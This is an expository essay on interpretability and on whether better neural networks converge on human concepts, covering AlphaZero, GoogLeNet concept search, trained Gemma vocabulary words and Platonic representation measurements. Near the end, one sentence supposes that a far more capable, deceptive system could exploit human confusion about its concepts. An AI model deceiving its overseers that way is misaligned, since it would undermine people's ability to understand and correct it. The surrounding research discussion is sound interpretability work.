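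These ideas are unfamiliar mainly in how they combine familiar ones. Players already know about provoking weaknesses, gaining space and sacrificing pieces. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural" but could explain why it worked. Schut and colleagues warn that any description will sound like existing concepts, because words already have meanings. Still, the players' comments suggest they came to understand at least some of the plans, so "alien" fits only in the mild sense.

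Limited calculation is a harder obstacle to overcome. AlphaZero can choose a complicated defence because it can examine the consequences, while a person may sensibly prefer a simpler move. Someone could understand the idea behind such a defence and still be unable to tell when it works. The puzzles test both understanding and calculation, so a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing.

### Pictures of what a classifier uses

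*Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) automates the search for concepts in image classifiers that people would not have thought to look for. The method generates pictures with Stable Diffusion and measures how much they matter to a classifier. For example, to learn what GoogLeNet, the network behind blbadger's opposites, uses to recognise zebras, the method finds the direction in one of GoogLeNet's layers that separates a set of generated pictures from random pictures. If a small move in that direction raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the set scores 0.9.

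The program starts from short prompts based on the photographs. It repeatedly chooses a prompt, makes two sets of pictures, and adjusts the generator to favour the set with the higher score. For zebras, it produced stripes, muddy ground, and a background of trees that came from the prompt "running".

In a survey, people saw a picture from a category and then two concepts with similar importance scores, one made by the generator and one cut from photographs by an earlier method. The "exploration gap" is roughly the share of answers in which people failed to recognise a concept as important.

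| Concept | Gap for laypeople | Gap for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 91.54% | 65.45% |
| Pieces of photographs | 6.54% | 10.45% |

Part of this difference is unsurprising, since a patch of zebra is obviously related to a zebra. Moreover, the survey measured whether people expected the classifier to use a concept rather than whether they had the concept. The respondents knew what trees and mud were, but hadn't realised that GoogLeNet might use them to recognise a zebra.

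Taparia and colleagues came closer to teaching in a separate study. They asked 19 machine-learning engineers which of the generated concepts mattered for zebras. All of them chose stripes, some also chose mud, and most missed the trees. The engineers then saw a map of where each concept appeared in a photograph. Afterwards, 94.7% agreed that the map helped them understand the network better, and 84.2% that it gave them new insights. These are the engineers' own impressions. Asking them to predict how GoogLeNet would respond to new photographs, such as one of a zebra indoors, would have tested whether they had learned something.

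The method is also more likely to find familiar concepts than unfamiliar ones, because the prompts are in ordinary language and Stable Diffusion was trained on human pictures and captions. Taparia and colleagues also tried gibberish prompts, but these produced no useful concepts. That could mean the classifier has few concepts beyond ordinary language, or that the generator cannot generate images of them.

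The same program could search for opposites if it favoured the set with the lower score. A set scores 0 if moving towards it never raises the zebra score. The search should then produce pictures of what counts against a zebra. Because the generator drawing them has learned what pictures look like, the search would not need the blurring that blbadger used.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from positions without naming what the positions have in common. Hewitt and colleagues argue that in other fields, people will need new words for machines' concepts. They accept that a long description might work instead, but think it would be hard to combine with other words. Someone who has the word "house" can form "houseboat", but it would be awkward to do the same with a paragraph about walls and roofs. A new word also discourages people from assuming that the machine's concept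 matches one of their own.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector e that represents it. Each training example contains a prompt x that uses the word, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training looks for the vector that minimises the average of

L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is a penalty that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer rather than the rejected one. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

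Hewitt and colleagues first used trained words to teach human concepts to Google's language model Gemma. When they asked it to "ensure" that an answer had a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, the answer was never the right length in their tests. With a trained word in place of "ensure", many more answers were. They trained another word to mean variety and had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With it, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

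A third word communicated a concept in the other direction, from machine to people. The researchers had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to train a word for whatever Gemma rates as good. When they added the word to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma answered in effusive, rich language. They then asked for an answer that was "extremely not" the word, and Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes.

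Gemma's refusal is not the bad recipe most people would expect as the opposite of a good one, but it makes some sense because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. Gemma's own scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for 50 answers meant to be extremely good and 3.2 for 50 meant to be extremely not good. This opposite came from using the ordinary word "not" in the request, without reversing the sign of the vector. The phrase "extremely not good" may also suggest danger even without the new word, so it would help to compare the new word with plain "good" in the same request.

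Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a person can have a word for a concept without having the concept. Someone could type the new word and like the answers without being able to predict which answers Gemma would score highly. The experiments tested whether the word changed Gemma's behaviour, not whether people could learn its meaning. To test that, an experimenter could show people pairs of answers with Gemma's scores, then ask which answer in a new pair Gemma would score higher.

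### Teaching people a network's opposites

GoogLeNet's opposites would suit a similar experiment, because there is one for each of 1,000 categories. One group could study 200 categories, each paired with its opposite. A comparison group would see the same categories and pictures with the pairs shuffled, so it would get the same practice with strange pictures but have no rule to learn. Everyone would then see 40 new categories and choose the opposite of each from four pictures.

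The wrong answers would need to be chosen carefully. The opposites of dogs are usually dogs, so a participant could pick the only dog among the choices without having learned anything else. For a border collie, all four pictures should therefore be opposites of dog breeds. Someone who guessed would get 10 of the 40 right on average, and 16 or more only about 3% of the time.

Neither Shane nor blbadger reports a study of this kind. The test in which people tried to pick the image that inhibits a feature came close, but it had 15 trials per layer, too few to show what people could have learned from hundreds of examples.

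If the people who studied the true pairs did better than the comparison group, they would have learned at least part of GoogLeNet's rule. The experimenter could then ask them to write it down and give their descriptions to people who had seen no examples. If the newcomers did as well, ordinary words would be enough to express the rule. If they did badly, the trained participants might have learned something they could not put into words. A new word might then help, because calling the opposite of a piano "insects" could distract people from whatever else the pictures have in common.

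If the trained group did no better, a small network trained on the same 200 pairs could show whether people had missed a rule, as with the inhibiting images. If the network failed too, the opposites might be arbitrary, or 200 examples might be too few.

Even if people learn a rule easily, it might be a by-product that the network doesn't use. For example, people could probably learn to predict photographic negatives with practice, but a network that sorts ordinary photographs may never use negatives.

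## Do better networks have more human categories?

Teaching people a network's categories would matter less if better networks had fewer unfamiliar ones. Some researchers expect this, because the same world shapes both people and networks. Others expect the most capable networks to move away from human categories. So far, larger networks seem to match one another more closely in which things they represent as similar. They match much less closely in the distances between things, and the opposite of an image depends on what lies far from it.

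### Reasons to expect convergence

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a general argument for convergence. A few facts about an animal, such as that it is a cat and that it is hungry, help to predict things elsewhere, such as where the mice will hide and what its owner will buy, while the position of each hair matters only to things very close to the cat. Wentworth hypothesizes that most things have a short summary of this kind, that human concepts are mostly these summaries, and that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones because they are useful for so many purposes.

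In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader objects that people form different abstractions even though their brains are nearly identical. Languages and academic fields divide things up differently, and some ancient cultures had no zero. Another reader describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies.

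Wentworth accepts that different minds may need different concepts. People on an equatorial island, for example, may never need the concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. This would help explain how people can learn what a word means from a few examples. It also leaves room for alien concepts, because a network could find useful abstractions that people haven't discovered, just as some cultures hadn't discovered zero.

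*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions. Minds could therefore converge on similar abstractions even if his mathematics were wrong.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that models either well should recover some of the same structure.

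Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike as the networks improve. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, which should keep large networks from each settling on a different complicated one.

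They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell things that occur together from things that don't. Its best representation then makes the similarity between a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing both together. If cats appear in 10% of scenes and sofas in 20%, they would appear together in 2% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 6%, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. If ships also appear in 20% of scenes but share only 0.2% of them with cats, the logarithm is about −2.3.

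The formula depends only on what occurs together, so a network that learned from photographs and one that learned from sentences would learn the same similarities. The proof assumes that photographs and sentences preserve all the information about an event, and real ones don't. But when Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how they occur together in photographs, and again by how language models represent them, both arrangements resembled the arrangement that describes human colour perception.

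If two networks gave every pair of pictures the same similarity, they would also share some opposites. Their vectors could differ only by a rotation or mirror reflection of the whole space. Negating the cat's vector before or after such a change gives the same result, so the negated cat would lie near the same pictures in both networks.

Good performance alone may not produce this agreement. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which training can lead to perfect convergence. In that model, most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not share a representation, so something about the training process has to select the ones that do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on what real networks would be converging towards.

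### Reasons to expect divergence

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons why advanced systems might form abstractions unlike ours:

- There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and the human way may depend on human needs and brains.
- Unfamiliar abstractions may work better. Inventing them costs computing power, but a new mathematical concept can make a hard problem easy.
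- The true structure of the world may be very different from how people picture it, in which case a more accurate model would look stranger to us.

If many ways of dividing up the world are equally good, separately trained networks might differ from one another as well as from people, but if the most accurate categories are strange to people, the best networks should agree with one another and all differ from people. So agreement among networks is not enough to show that their categories are human.

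Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Feature Visualization*, has suggested that networks become easier to interpret as they approach human ability and harder again once they exceed it. This is a conjecture rather than a measured trend. evhub (2019) described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, but cautioned that this interpretation might not match what Olah believes. In the version that Del Rivo takes up, a weak network has a confused concept of a dog, a better one uses features that people recognise, and a still better one might use features that people don't.

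Del Rivo doubts that the last stage applies to perceptual concepts such as dogs, chairs and roundness. Once a system can pick out dogs reliably, there may be no better features for the task than the ones people use. Physics has replaced many of the ancient Greeks' concepts but has hardly changed their concept of a dog. Theoretical concepts are therefore much more likely to become alien. Del Rivo also expects new concepts in specialised activities, since nobody would need the concept of a pawn without chess. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans fit this expectation.

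A weakness of the argument about dogs is that a network can have a human category, such as "deer", and still use alien features to decide what belongs in it. The experiments with altered photographs showed that classifiers can recognise deer partly by patterns that people cannot see. Better performance might bring a network's labels for deer photographs closer to people's without making the features it uses any more human.

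### Do better networks resemble one another?

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues gave both the same pictures and listed each picture's nearest neighbours in each network. If four of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a cat are the same in both networks, that picture's score is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all the pictures.

Researchers compared 78 vision networks in this way, using photographs of places, and grouped them by how well they did on a range of other visual tasks. The stronger networks agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did.

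Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether a vision network's neighbours for each picture matched a language model's neighbours for its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision networks more closely. CLIP, a vision network that learned from pictures and captions together, matched the language models most closely. The match weakened after CLIP was trained further to sort pictures into ImageNet categories, which suggests that training on a narrow task can make a network less similar to the others.

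The highest score between a vision network and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). The best-matched networks therefore shared far more neighbours than expected by chance, but still fewer than two in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. Part of it probably comes from information missing from the captions, because scores rose when they used more detailed ones.

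These scores are only indirect evidence about human categories. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so a vision network that agrees with a language model probably shares some groupings with people. But people also took the photographs and chose the tasks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make systems that reason as people do, which could make networks more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Networks can also agree with one another while disagreeing with people. For example, classifiers usually gave the same labels as one another to fooling images that people labelled differently.

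Freiesleben reports that in the project that matched units with outlined objects, deeper and wider networks had more matching units. But even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units matched any human concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

Later experiments make it harder to link these matches with better performance. Several common training methods make units less selective without reducing the network's accuracy. When researchers discouraged units from responding to only one class, accuracy sometimes improved, and when they encouraged it, accuracy fell. The networks may still have had human concepts, since a concept can involve many units at once. Counting recognisable units is therefore a poor way to tell whether a better network has more human concepts.

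### Agreement about neighbours and agreement about the whole layout

Larger networks can also look alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, when vectors are long and there are few pictures, many measures show some similarity even between unrelated sets of vectors. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

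To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that a picture of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge. They recalculated the best match each time and found the score t that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. The corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. Scores below t become zero. Suppose two large networks score 0.40 with t at 0.30, and two small ones score 0.20 with t at 0.05. The large pair seems twice as similar, but the corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.16.

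They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in one network with all those in the other, so it reflects the whole layout. The correction lowered the correlation between this score and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for another measure of the whole layout, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours.

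Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near one another, but not on the wider layout or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, because networks with the same layout must have the same neighbours, though networks with the same neighbours can have different layouts. They note that a lack of evidence for a shared layout does not rule one out.

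*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures cover the whole layout and depend on exact distances. The paper therefore uses a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items using the set of links with the shortest total length. This always takes 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common.

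This score was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs of models after the same correction, and it generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then gave each shared link less weight when the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled lengths in the two networks. With a smaller τ, the same difference in length lowers the weight more. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The table gives the average agreement after weighting, as a share of the unweighted score.

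| τ | Nearest neighbours | Shortest set of links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because a stricter rule gives less credit for the same mismatch. More importantly, larger models lost much of their advantage as the rule became stricter. Agreement about exact distances therefore grows less reliably with model size than agreement about which items are linked. You et al. found the same pattern when they compared language models with networks that process video.

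However, their global measure also captures a lot of local structure. The shortest set of links always connects each item to its nearest neighbour if there are no ties, so at least half of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. This helps explain why the two scores ranked the 204 pairs of models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. We may learn little from a shared set of links about which items are farthest apart, and You and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of global structure may behave differently.

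### Shared neighbours without shared opposites

Suppose two networks place 20 photographs of cats, 20 of birds and 20 of cars along a line. Each group forms a tight cluster, and the photographs within it are arranged the same way in both networks.

| Network | Cats | Birds | Cars | Farthest from cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 | 9 | Cars |
| Second | 0 | 9 | 5 | Birds |

Every photograph has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so the nearest-neighbour score is a perfect 1. Of the 59 links in the shortest set of links, 57 lie within the clusters, so the networks share about 97% of the set. But the kind of picture farthest from a cat differs between the two networks.

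Reflection through the mean also gives different opposites. The average position is about 4.7 in both networks, so a cat at 0 moves to about 9.3, next to the cars in the first network and the birds in the second. CKA does detect the change, giving a score of about 0.37 instead of 1. Measures that depend on the whole layout are therefore more relevant to opposites, and their rise with network size largely disappeared after correction.

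Some comparisons with people would also miss this difference. Psychologists often study how people group things by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can get an equivalent answer from a network by finding which two of the three vectors are closest. In this example, birds and cars are 4 units apart in both networks, closer than either is to cats, so given one picture of each, both networks would pick the cat. If two of the pictures came from the same cluster, both would pick the third. Odd-one-out questions about these three groups therefore can't reveal that the networks have different opposites, although adding a fourth group might. Similarly, a person and a network could agree on many such questions and still disagree about what is least like a cat.

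Real networks have hundreds of dimensions and many more groups, so their differences may not be this simple. But the example shows why evidence about neighbours cannot settle the question about opposites.

### Comparing opposites across networks

Huh, Gröger, You and their colleagues did not compare opposites. Shane used one BigGAN and warned that another BigGAN might give different results, and blbadger used one GoogLeNet. The closest evidence comes from the small models that agreed strongly on how classes were arranged only when their data had a lot of structure. Image networks might or might not agree in this way, because they learn from highly structured photographs but also have peculiarities of their own, such as metamers that other networks don't recognise.

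Comparing two networks directly would be fairly easy. For each of the 1,024 pictures that Gröger and colleagues used, an experimenter could list the ten others that are least similar to it in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated lists would share about 1% of their entries.

A few unusual pictures might be far from everything, though, and appear on almost every list. To account for this, the experimenter could also compare the cat's list in one network with the piano's list in the other. If the two cat lists shared four pictures and mismatched lists shared 3.5 on average, very little of the agreement would be specific to the cat. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether opposites converge as neighbours do.

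An experimenter could test opposites made by lowering a class score by training GoogLeNet five times from different random starting points. Each copy would produce an opposite of the Ibizan hound, and the other four would score that picture. If all four also gave it an unusually low hound score, the copies would have learned some of the same evidence against hounds. If only the copy that made the picture gave it a low score, the picture would mostly reflect chance differences in that copy's training. Comparing scores would be better than comparing labels, because two copies could give almost the same picture different labels.

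A network could also have only human categories and still produce strange opposites. "Cat" is a useful category because knowing that something is a cat helps to predict how it will behave. This doesn't require a category for the opposite of a cat, and people don't have one. Making a network more human might therefore make its cats more recognisable but leave their opposites just as strange.

### When a human label stops fitting

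Researchers often name the features inside a network after human concepts, such as "wheel" or "fur". If networks are converging on human categories, these names should become more reliable as networks improve. But if networks match human categories only for familiar things, a name could fit a feature in every ordinary test and still be wrong for an unusual input.

Freiesleben gives the example of a researcher who looks for the direction that represents basketballs by finding one that separates pictures with basketballs from pictures without them. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may represent "orange" instead. Both labels fit every picture the researcher collected, so the mistake appears only with a picture of another orange object, such as a carrot.

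Looking at the other end of the direction might expose this kind of mistake. If moving away from "basketball" made a picture bluer and left the ball in place, "orange" would be a better name for the direction. Opposites could therefore be useful even when the network doesn't use them as concepts, although the researcher would still have to check the new name on real photographs.

Philosophers have a related puzzle called the disjunction problem. If a feature responds to both basketballs and carrots, it might represent basketballs and sometimes respond in error, or it might represent "basketball or carrot" and respond correctly each time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis cannot solve this problem. Even if two networks matched perfectly in which pictures they represent as similar, it could still be unclear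 what either one represents. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to take into account how networks use their representations in tasks.

A label could also fail when someone transfers it from one network to another, as in the cat example. A researcher might name the direction that leads away from cats in the first network "vehicle", because cars are at the far end. That name would be wrong in the second network, where birds are at the far end. Checking that both networks have the same nearest neighbours would not reveal the error.

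Freiesleben notes that some tools already explain a network's decisions by assuming that its units represent human concepts, so users get a wrong explanation when that assumption is wrong. Del Rivo worries more about systems far more capable than people. Explaining their concepts to us might be like a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500, and a deceptive system could exploit our confusion.

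One response is to make a network use human concepts. Freiesleben describes concept bottleneck models, which engineers train with labels for chosen concepts as well as for the final answer. A bird classifier might have to identify the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak before naming the species. This method needs a large set of labelled examples, which usually isn't available. The labels also cover only the pictures in that set, so someone would still have to check that the network's "beak" output responds to the same feature in pictures unlike those it was trained on.
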